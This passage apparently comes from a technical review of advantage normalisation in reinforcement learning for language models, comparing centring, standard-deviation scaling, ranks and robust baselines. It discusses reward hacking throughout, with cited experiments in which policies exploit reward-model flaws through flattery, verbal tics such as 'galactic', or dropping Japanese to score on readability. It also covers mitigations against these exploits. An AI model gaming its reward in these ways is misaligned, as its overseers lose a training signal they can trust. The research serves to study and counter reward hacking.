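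Yu attributes the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong, but the correctness filter also removes groups in which every answer is right. Spread scaling gives the shortest answer in those groups a large advantage too, and with a starting accuracy of 71.5%, they were probably more common than the all-wrong groups. The experiment does not separate the effects of the two kinds of group.

The original DAPO software showed the same problem. When it filtered on total reward, it never sampled extra responses in 40 steps, and accuracy fell to 16.0% without triggering an error message. Filtering on correctness instead led it to sample extra responses in 29 steps, and accuracy rose to 76.3%.

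As the cancellation would suggest, reducing the penalty's coefficient to 0.1 did not prevent the collapse. The kind of quirk did matter. In single runs, accuracy stayed above 73% with either a reward for longer wrong answers or a reward for correct formatting. Yu suggests that padding and formatting leave the reasoning intact, whereas extreme shortening removes it.

### Several rewards added together

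Developers often add several rewards, for instance one for accuracy and one for readability. The reward that varies most within a group then has the most influence on the advantages. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large,

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $R_i$ and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the sum. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Centring gives the same correlations, because dividing the sum by one number does not change the balance between its parts.

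MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}$$

Each of $K$ uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt K$ with the advantage, which is 0.71 for both rewards in the example.

Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One output in plain English scored 0.99 for readability. The last column below shows how often a language model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's.

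| Training | Readability | Accuracy | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.65 | – |
| GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Centring (Dr. GRPO) | 0.77 | 0.63 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.66 | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO also had the highest preference rate with the other two models tested on this task. But standardising each reward separately can magnify small differences. If all the translations of a sentence are almost equally readable, a tiny difference in readability counts as much as a large difference in accuracy. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* includes a related method that standardises the prediction bonus separately and caps its contribution. With this method, the success rate did not collapse, but it ended at 27.9% and 32.1% in two runs, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% without the bonus.

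### When one reward is easier to earn

Giving two rewards equal influence can cause problems, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. For example, a mathematics answer might earn one point for being correct and one for being short. A short guess always earns the point for length. A full solution is more likely to be correct but may be too long.

In their model, each strategy earns both points with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, the guess earns only the point for length, while the full solution earns the point for correctness with probability $\rho$ and nothing if it fails. The guess therefore has the higher expected total, by

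$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, a guess earns 1.10 points on average and a full solution 1.01, even though the guess is correct only 10% of the time and the full solution 91%. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update eventually makes the policy guess every time, whichever strategy it favoured at first. Centring and MO-GRPO lead to the same outcome because they also treat the two rewards as equals.

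Giving the point for length a smaller weight $w$ changes the difference in expected points to $(1-\eta)(w-\rho)$, so the full solution earns more points on average if its chance of success $\rho$ is greater than $w$. That chance varies between problems and models, which may explain why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Lower weights generally delayed the collapse without preventing it. With spread scaling, the weight cancels in groups where every answer is wrong, so lowering it has no effect there.

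Trust-Anchored Gating rewards brevity only when the answer is correct. Short wrong answers then earn no more than long ones, so a group of wrong answers again provides no training signal. To decide which reward should come first, the method briefly trains on each reward alone and picks the one that changes the policy least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. It picked correctness in every setting tested.

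A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for brevity had a 58.1% chance of giving at least one correct answer in four attempts under this method, compared with 22.0% under simple addition. Responses were also 44% shorter than when the model trained on correctness alone.

### Small advantages late in training

Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch avoids magnifying a single group of near-ties, as long as other groups in the batch vary more. But it can magnify small differences late in training, when rewards vary little across the batch. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that advantages should shrink as a policy approaches the best it can do, so that the updates fade. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation scales them back up to full size, along with any errors in their estimates.

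Suppose that the policy succeeds 99% of the time on every prompt and the baseline is exact. A success then has an advantage of 0.01 and a failure has an advantage of −0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.1, changes these to about +0.1 and −10. At a pass rate of 50%, the corresponding values are +1 and −1. If some of the failures are verifier errors, the division gives each error about ten times as much influence.

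Qi and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a critic and one response per prompt, on 1,460 problems that it could already solve. With batch normalisation, the largest advantages grew as the model approached a perfect score, but without it they stayed small. Training rewards were similar, but the model trained without normalisation did better on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which was not in the training data.

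Sigma scaling has the same effect in genetic algorithms by design, but this is useful only if the small differences that remain are real.

### Zero-sum advantages and reward hacking

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ERPO*, claim that normalising advantages within a group prevents reward hacking. Their method adjusts the advantage of each token according to how uncertain the model was when it wrote it, and then standardises the results. The advantages in each group therefore satisfy

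$$\sum A=0,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(A)=1$$

They argue that a model cannot raise every advantage at once, because any gain for one token must come at the expense of others.

If every response to a prompt has the same quirk and earns the same extra reward for it, subtracting the mean removes the benefit. But reward hacking only requires responses with the quirk to score higher than those without it. In the example of equally good answers, half of them flattering, spread scaling gives every flattering answer +1 and every other answer −1. The advantages add up to zero and have a variance of 1, but these constraints don't determine which traits are rewarded, so each update still makes flattery more common.

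The variance condition makes the problem worse because it keeps the advantages at full size however small the differences in reward become. This magnified the prediction bonus and the length penalty. Centring also produces advantages that add up to zero, but they shrink as the differences in reward do, and centring avoided the collapse in both experiments.

As another safeguard, ERPO uses the sign of a response's overall advantage to decide whether to reinforce or discourage its more confident tokens. This ties token-level credit to the final answer, but it offers no protection if that answer's score is wrong. In the experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.7% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with ERPO, compared with 19.4% with GRPO. Those results measure accuracy on problems with known answers and do not test the claim about reward hacking.

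## Outliers, noise and rank rewards

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences in reward, but it also limits the effect of a single extreme score. Suppose a reward model scores eight responses to a prompt. Seven are ordinary and score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The eighth is no better than the others but exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 100. The table compares the advantages under centring, spread scaling and ranks, with the ranks spaced evenly from −2 to +2.

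| Form | Seven ordinary responses | Exploiting response | Gap between the scores of 1 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | −15 to −9 | +84 | 6 |
| Spread scaling | −0.47 to −0.28 | +2.64 | 0.19 |
| Ranks | −2 to +1.43 | +2 | 3.43 |

With centring, the exploiting response has by far the largest advantage, and a higher score would make that advantage larger still. With spread scaling, no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit and shows that the differences among the other advantages shrink towards zero as the outlier's score rises. If the eighth response had scored 4, the advantages of the responses scoring 1 and 7 would have been 3.2 apart instead of 0.19. With the outlier, the advantages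 give almost no information about which ordinary response is best, and training discourages all seven.

Ranks avoid both problems. The exploiting response gets +2 whether it scores 8 or 100. The ordinary responses keep their spacing, and the best three get positive advantages.

Another option is to change the baseline. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the group mean with the median, which a single score can barely move. The median here is 4.5, so the responses scoring 5, 6 and 7 again have positive advantages. But Li and colleagues prove that a better baseline is not enough. Without any division, the exploiting response still has an advantage of +95.5. Dividing by the root-mean-square distance from the median reduces it to +2.82 but squeezes the ordinary responses into a range from −0.10 to +0.07. Their method therefore compresses each response's distance $u$ from a robust baseline before dividing:

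$$\chi(u)=\frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}$$

Small distances hardly change, and no distance can exceed $\kappa$. With $\kappa=5$ and a baseline of 4.5, the exploiting response gets +2.04 and the others range from −1.17 to +0.91. Unlike ranks, these advantages still depend on how far apart the scores are.

### The exploit still wins

None of these forms discourages the exploiting response, because the reward model ranks it first, but they change how fast the exploit spreads. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains the exploit at first, and every such response scores 100. Under the replicator equation with groups of eight, the exploit reaches 999 responses in 1,000 after about 0.16 units of time with centring, 5.8 with spread scaling and 6.9 with ranks. If the rank advantages were shrunk to the same overall size as the spread-scaled ones, the exploit would take 9.0 units to spread that far.

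Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, prove more generally that no test using only the training scores can always distinguish an inflated score from a deserved one. The same eight scores could come from eight sound judgments or from seven sound judgments and an error. Discouraging the exploit therefore requires other information, such as a second assessment of the response.

### Is the order more reliable than the gaps?

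The case for ranks is that reward models order responses more reliably than they estimate the gaps in quality between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *GOPO* that this follows from training the models on people's choices between pairs of responses, but do not measure the difference in reliability.

The argument is strongest for large gaps between scores. Under the usual statistical model, people would prefer the higher-scoring response 99.3% of the time with a gap of 5 points and 99.995% of the time with a gap of 10. Human choices would be nearly the same in both cases, so the training data provide little evidence of how far above the others an outlier should score.

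The size of a gap matters more when the gap is small. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to a preference of only 52.5%, so under the reward model's estimate either response is almost equally likely to be the better one. Ranks put neighbouring responses in a group of eight 0.57 apart whether the gap is small or large. They therefore discard the evidence of how close the rewards were, and they magnify near-ties much as spread scaling does.

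### Training on ranks

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) replaces GRPO's spread-scaled rewards with the ranks from −2 to +2. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on Reddit summarisation, general chat and instruction following, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and eight responses per prompt. GPT-5 judged pairs of outputs on five criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and the majority decided the winner. The table shows how often GOPO's output won at each of three sampling temperatures, with both methods' checkpoints taken from the same stage of training.

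| Model | Summaries, all checkpoints | Summaries, end of training | Chat, all checkpoints | Chat, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 51–62% | 53–58% | 47–57% | 50–54% |
| 4 billion | 46–60% | 49–54% | 47–60% | 52–55% |
| 8 billion | 52–61% | 54–58% | 46–59% | 56–59% |

GOPO usually won slightly more than half the comparisons. It reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, but that reward comes from the same reward model used in training, so it cannot show whether quality improved equally fast. When it reached that reward, GOPO's outputs won 50% to 53% of comparisons with those of the final GRPO model.

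Part of the faster progress may come from larger steps. The mean squared advantage is 1 under spread scaling and

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

under GOPO, which is 1.71 for groups of eight. A typical advantage is therefore about 31% larger at the same learning rate. Choi and colleagues point out that this makes the policy move away from the starting model faster, and they observed a steeper rise in the KL divergence. A fairer test would give GRPO a higher learning rate or compare the two policies after they had moved equally far.

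### Rewards from pairwise verdicts

A generative reward model is a language model that, instead of scoring a response, reads two responses, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. To get a number from it, developers usually have it compare each response with one reference response and take the probability of the word that names the winner. After written reasoning, that probability is often close to 0 or 1. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a model that judges one response at a time, where 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

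Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) counts wins instead. One version compares the sampled responses with one another, and the other compares each with a fixed set of anchor responses that the reference policy generates before training. Wang and colleagues used eight samples and eight anchors per prompt, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. They trained the scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences. The table gives results for reward models with 8 billion parameters and a policy that reasons before answering. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, WildBench scores answers to real users' requests out of 100, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

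| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Probability of winning | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Extra computation does not explain the improvement. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the same number of judgments, win counts within the group scored 36.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and win counts against anchors scored 35.8. Majority voting on the older kind of reward scored 32.8, and averaging its probabilities scored 30.1. However, the older reward uses only one reference response, while RRC compares each sample with seven or eight different texts, so some of the gain may come from the wider comparison rather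 than the use of ranks.

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward should also reflect how much better one response is than another, and that win counts do this. The second claim is doubtful for comparisons within the group. As with the image win rates described earlier, a consistent judge produces evenly spaced win counts however similar the responses are. When the verdicts form a cycle, RRC can replace them with a single ranking that fits the votes closely, which restores the even spacing. Leaving out this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger one.

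Anchors preserve more information about the gaps in quality between responses. If the judge is consistent, two responses receive different rewards only when at least one anchor falls between them, so a larger difference in quality usually means a larger difference in wins. Each response's reward also does not depend on the other samples until GRPO normalises it. However, if every response in a group beats all eight anchors, they all receive the same reward and the group provides no training signal. Performance rose as the number of anchors increased, but levelled off or fell slightly at 256.

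### One unsupported score affects the whole group

Tian and colleagues show that when a second assessment suggests a response's score is inflated, reducing that response's advantage after the advantages have been normalised is too late. Suppose seven responses score 0, one scores well above them, and the second assessment supports a weight of only 0.01 for the outlier.

| Method | Advantage of the outlier | Advantage of each other response |
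|---|---|---|
| Spread scaling | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Spread scaling, then the weight | +0.03 | −0.38 |
| The weight in the mean, the standard deviation and the advantage | +0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 in size | at most 0.0014 in size |

Applying the weight after normalisation nearly removes the reward for the exploit, but training still discourages the seven other responses because the inflated score raised the baseline. STAR-GRPO uses the weights when it estimates the baseline, caps the resulting advantages and then reduces them further if the whole group is unreliable.

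Tian and colleagues tested this on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 16 responses per prompt. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each response against a list of criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave each response a second score without using the list. A response kept its full weight if its reward exceeded the second score by up to about 0.16, but only 7% of its weight if the gap was 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the trained models and had no role in training.

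| Measure | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the training judge | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Score from the independent judge | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Criteria credited in training but rejected by the independent judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

The model trained with STAR-GRPO earned a lower training reward but did better in independent evaluation, as expected if it exploited the training judge less. The comparison with plain GRPO cannot separate the benefit of a second judge from that of applying the weights before normalisation. Tian and colleagues also tested a policy that could exploit a mismatch in how its text reached the reward model. STAR-GRPO prevented this exploitation, but in that test it also optimised a corrected score, so the weights were not the only protection.

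The method depends on the two assessments making different errors. If both overrate a response by the same amount, their disagreement reveals nothing.

### Reward over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effects of exploiting a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised responses against the proxy and scored them with the gold model. Strong optimisation could raise the proxy score while lowering the gold score. Researchers usually plot both scores against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to show how far the policy can move before further optimisation lowers the gold score.

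*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of experiment with centred rewards and a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy score kept rising. The proxy's accuracy at ranking the policy's own responses also fell towards 50%, the level of chance. This weakens the case for using ranks late in training, when the order of the scores may be no more reliable than their size.

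The problem also occurs in larger models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps with centred rewards and groups of 16. In both clinical counselling and creative writing, the reward model's scores kept rising after results on outside benchmarks began to fall. The counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing benchmark score from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic".

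Their remedy changes the reward during training. Every five steps, another language model reads a sample of responses, looks for undesirable habits the reward model seems to favour, and can write a new penalty. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalised habit in a response. Final scores rose to 3.80 for counselling and 60.5 for writing. Retraining the reward model on the habits this method found was not enough to prevent reward hacking.

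Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, instead update part of the reward model throughout training, using the policy's internal activity as an extra input. Adding this method to RLOO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points.

### Advantages whose sign could flip

Ono and colleagues also estimate how easily an error in the reward model could reverse the sign of each advantage. Many reward models convert a response into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and compute the score as a weighted sum $w\cdot h$ plus a constant. With centring, the advantage is then $A_j=w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average. The smallest change in the weights that can bring this advantage to zero has size

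$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

An advantage is fragile if it is small or if the response's features are far from the group's average. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against and $\Delta_j$ is the size of the advantage divided by the features' distance from the average. For example, if two responses both have an advantage of +2, their features are at distances of 1 and 8, and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, their new advantages are +1.5 and −2.

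SignCert-PO uses the reward model's features as well as its scores, so it can discourage a response that the reward model ranks first. It may also discourage a good but unusual response. The setting for $\epsilon$ fixes the share of responses in each batch whose advantages change sign, and this share was 40% in a test of different group sizes.

The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained policy's output to a reference response. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions.

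| Task and model | Before training | Centring | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The method helped most when the proxy was small or had little training data. With Pythia 1B, SignCert-PO ended with a higher gold score than the centred run reached at any point. But with a very weak KL penalty of 0.001, the gold score collapsed under both methods. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which developers can't measure when the true reward is unknown.

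### Comparing forms on one reward model

A reward can limit the influence of outliers without comparing responses within the group. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations of the same reward model's scores under PPO, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They proposed Preference as Reward, which uses $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward model's estimated probability that the response is preferred to a reference response. With a reference score of 4, the outlier in the opening example gets a reward of 1.00 and the best ordinary response gets 0.95. After centring, their advantages are +0.44 and +0.39.

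| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

These are length-controlled win rates from AlpacaEval 2. Standardising by running averages changes all rewards in almost the same way, so it barely affects which responses training favours. The two successful transformations keep rewards between 0 and 1, which can also make the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate on its own. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from Preference as Reward under GRPO, and suggest that much of its value comes from stabilising the critic.

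A brief search found no experiment that compares centred, spread-scaled and ranked rewards from one reward model at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The closest test of ranked rewards is the image-generation experiment that turned one reward model's scores into win rates, but it did not include centring alone. If KL divergence is not matched, a type of reward that changes the policy more slowly can look safer only because over-optimisation has not yet begun.

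## Loss of variety and premature convergence

A policy can lose variety even when its reward is perfectly accurate. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt while making its attempts more alike. This matters when a user or program can choose among many attempts. Researchers call this diversity collapse, but their measures of it can give conflicting results.

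### Measures that disagree

Entropy is the average of $-\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses. It is 0 for a policy that always gives the same response and $\ln n$ for one that chooses evenly among $n$ responses. Studies usually report it per token, as the average uncertainty about the next token, so it also counts harmless differences in wording. Other studies count the distinct final answers in a sample, or report pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $N$ sampled responses are correct, the standard estimate is

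$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain a correct one.

The table compares five policies for one prompt, assuming that each method of solution always produces the same text.

| Policy | Entropy | Distinct answers | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right and nine wrong answers, 10% each | 2.30 | 10 | 10% | 57% |
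| Ten wrong answers, 10% each | 2.30 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| One right and one wrong answer, 50% each | 0.69 | 2 | 50% | 99.6% |
| The right answer by four methods, 25% each | 1.39 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The right answer by one method | 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The third policy has lower entropy and fewer answers than the first, but a higher pass@8. Of these three measures, only entropy differs between the last two policies.

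For a single prompt, pass@$k$ depends only on the pass rate and rises with it, so average pass@$k$ falls only if the policy gets worse on some prompts. Suppose the pass rate is 20% on each of two prompts, and training raises one to 100% and lowers the other to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 20% to 50%, while average pass@32 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

### Two equally correct answers

Maximising any expected reward shifts probability from lower-scoring responses to the best ones, but does not favour variety among the best. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolving Language Models without Labels* that once every response is correct, a policy with one kind of solution scores as well as a policy with many. Since both policies maximise the objective, the update rule determines which one training produces.

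Take two correct answers, $a$ and $b$, with shares $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$, and let $A$ be the advantage of a correct answer. With one logit per answer, the ordinary gradient changes the logits by $\eta\,\pi_a A$ and $\eta\,\pi_b A$. The difference between the logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the shares, so

$$\Delta\ln\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = \eta\,(\pi_a-\pi_b)\,A$$

The more common answer gains on the other as long as $A$ is positive. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities stays constant, so the loss of variety comes from the ordinary gradient.

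The way the reward signal is computed affects how quickly the model loses variety. With pass-or-fail rewards, a pass rate of $p$ and very large groups, the advantage $A$ of a correct response is $1-p$ if only the group mean is subtracted from the reward, and $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ if the result is also divided by the group's standard deviation. At a pass rate of 90%, this division raises the advantage from 0.1 to about 0.33.

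On a single prompt, however, the policy follows the same path under every form. The figures below, which do not come from a published paper, assume that $a$ starts at 20%, $b$ at 10% and a single wrong answer at 70%.

| Pass rate | Ratio of $a$ to $b$ |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 43 to 1 |

Centring, spread scaling, mean scaling and a fixed reference all give this table, because on average their updates differ only in size, which changes how long the policy takes to pass through each stage. Going from 90% to 99% takes about five times as long as reaching 90% under centring, but less than twice as long under spread scaling. If training continues for a fixed number of steps after the prompt is mostly solved, spread scaling therefore removes more of answer $b$ than centring does.

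Penalties for wrong answers do not restore $b$ either. When a training step lowers the probability of a sampled wrong answer, the logit of every other answer rises in proportion to its current probability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, argue that this makes the loss of rare correct paths self-reinforcing, because such a path gets almost none of the freed probability and the policy then samples it even less often.

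### Drift when every answer is right

Centring prevents the loss of variety caused by random drift. Suppose that the correct answers $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 50%, and the advantage is the plain reward of 1. Each step makes the sampled answer more likely. The average change in the log-odds is zero, but the steps add up to a random walk. With one sample per step and a learning rate of 0.1, a typical split after 400 steps is roughly 80 to 20. The walk slows down as one answer becomes dominant, so a long run spends most of its time strongly favouring one answer, chosen by chance.

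With centring, a group whose answers are all right produces no update, so the split between $a$ and $b$ does not change. As long as some answers are wrong, chance can still favour $a$ or $b$ under either signal.

### The covariance law for entropy

In 2025 Ganqu Cui and colleagues derived a formula for how a policy-gradient step changes entropy. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, state it for a policy with separate logits and advantages that average zero:

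$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi_a,\;\pi_a A_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when more likely responses tend to have higher advantages. Under the replicator equation, the rate at which it falls equals the covariance between $\log\pi_a$ and $A_a$. This is the Price equation applied to the trait $-\log\pi$.

Entropy can also rise under this law. If the right answer has a share of 10% and a single wrong answer has the rest, training first raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69, where the two shares are equal, and then lowers it. Entropy falls more often than it rises because the answers that pretrained models favour tend to be right.

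Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, extend the formula to networks whose tokens share parameters:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^{\top}u(a')\big]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy, $L$ is a token's log-probability minus the average, and $u$ is the gradient of its log-probability. Reinforcing one token can therefore change the entropy through other tokens whose gradients point in a similar direction. If the gradients of different tokens are orthogonal, the formula again depends only on each token's own advantage and probability.

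Measurements support the law less well than its derivation suggests. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tracked the covariance and the fall in entropy during training and found generally weak rank correlations between them. They suspect the optimiser is the cause, since the theory assumes plain gradient descent and practical training uses a different optimiser.

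Experiments by Petrenko and colleagues help separate the effect of spread scaling from other causes. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks by using apps, and also trained the smaller model on competition mathematics. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy. LOOP, which omits the division by the standard deviation, behaved very similarly. RLOO, which also compares responses within a group, lost considerably less. It took one step on each batch of fresh responses, while GRPO and LOOP reused each batch for several steps. Reusing batches therefore explains more of the loss than within-group comparison or spread scaling does.

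Numerical precision also affected entropy. Training software often rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which on average makes a token's probability appear to have grown more than it has. Tokens with positive advantages then reach the upper clipping limit too early, which mostly holds back rare tokens. DAPO sets that limit at 28% instead of the usual 20% so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further. In one AppWorld setting, entropy still collapsed under DAPO, but it rose after Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. Similar numerical errors may have caused some reported collapses.

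### Do trained models solve fewer problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute over pass@$k$. It compared models trained with verifiers to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. The trained models' reasoning paths were already within the range of what the base models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve, whereas learning from a stronger model's outputs can add new reasoning patterns.

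Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the decline occurs but dispute the conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems, with eight responses per problem. The share of problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% at the start to 64.3% at the end, so by then most of the training went to problems with little left to gain.

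From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, rose by only 0.4 points, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell by 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues measure how much a problem can still contribute to pass@$k$ by the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

The derivative of pass@256 with respect to the pass rate $p$ is 256 when $p$ is zero and almost zero when $p$ is 1/8. Measured by pass@256, any problem with even one success in eight attempts is already solved. But a problem that counts as solved by this measure may still often produce no success in eight attempts. With a pass rate of 5%, a problem has a pass@256 above 99.999%, yet 66% of its groups of eight contain no success.

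To test the idea, they restricted updates to problems with a given number of successes. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops as the number of successes rose. The derivative explains why those updates could not help, but not why they did harm. The harm must come from parameters that the problems share.

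The successful version needs an absolute signal. Centring gives no update when all eight responses are wrong, so Chen and colleagues gave each response an uncentred reward of −1. The result fits the theorem by Nie and colleagues that penalising all-wrong groups raises pass@$G$. The drawback is that an absolute signal also keeps updating the model on all-correct groups, for which centring gives no update.

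The complete runs do not show that relative signals are worse overall. REINFORCE here uses rewards of +1 and −1 with a running average as its baseline. Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method Chen and colleagues propose, gives about two thirds of the weight to problems with no successes and none to those with four or more.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
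|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| REINFORCE | 75.5% | 92.0% | 10.4% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

REINFORCE makes no comparisons within groups, but it still reduced pass@256, including by 9.8 points on OlympiadBench and 8.5 on MinervaMath. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten points there is three problems, and each result comes from a single run.

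Training may also have taught the model to solve some new problems. Across the three benchmarks other than MATH-500, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes through the data, the model solved 70 of them at least once, but only three of them five times or more. A single success is weak evidence, since a problem with an unchanged, very low pass rate can easily yield no successes in one test and one in the next. There is stronger evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems. Of 711 problems that the base model had solved, the final model failed 152 in every attempt, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times.

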